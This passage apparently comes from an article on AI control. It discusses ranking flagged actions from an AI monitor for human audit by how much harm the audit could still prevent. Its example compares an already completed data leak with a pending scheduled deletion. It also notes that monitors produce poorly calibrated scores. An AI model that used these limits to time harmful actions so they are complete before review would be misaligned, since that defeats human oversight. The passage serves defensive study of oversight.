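Despite this improvement, the severity-weighted share of errors left unreviewed rose from 55% to 67%, and the review-value queue included none of the answers that overstated the scope of a claim. Park and colleagues set the repair and impact values by hand, and raising one set of assumptions by 0.2 erased the advantage. The test shows that the two rankings can differ, but because no human reviewers took part, it doesn't show how much a real audit team would gain.

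The distinction matters for catastrophic actions because some are already complete when an auditor sees them. Suppose two flagged actions would each cause a $1 million loss if harmful. The first has a 0.001 probability of being a harmful data leak, but the file has already left the company, so an audit could prevent only 10% of the loss. The second has a 0.0005 probability of being a harmful deletion, but it is scheduled for midnight, so an auditor could still stop it entirely. Auditing the first action would prevent an average of $100 in losses, and auditing the second would prevent $500, although the second is half as likely to be harmful.

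This calculation needs calibrated probabilities, as Park and colleagues acknowledge, but a monitor's scores for catastrophic actions are rarely good enough to provide them. Without calibrated probabilities, an operator can still put pending actions ahead of completed ones with similar scores.
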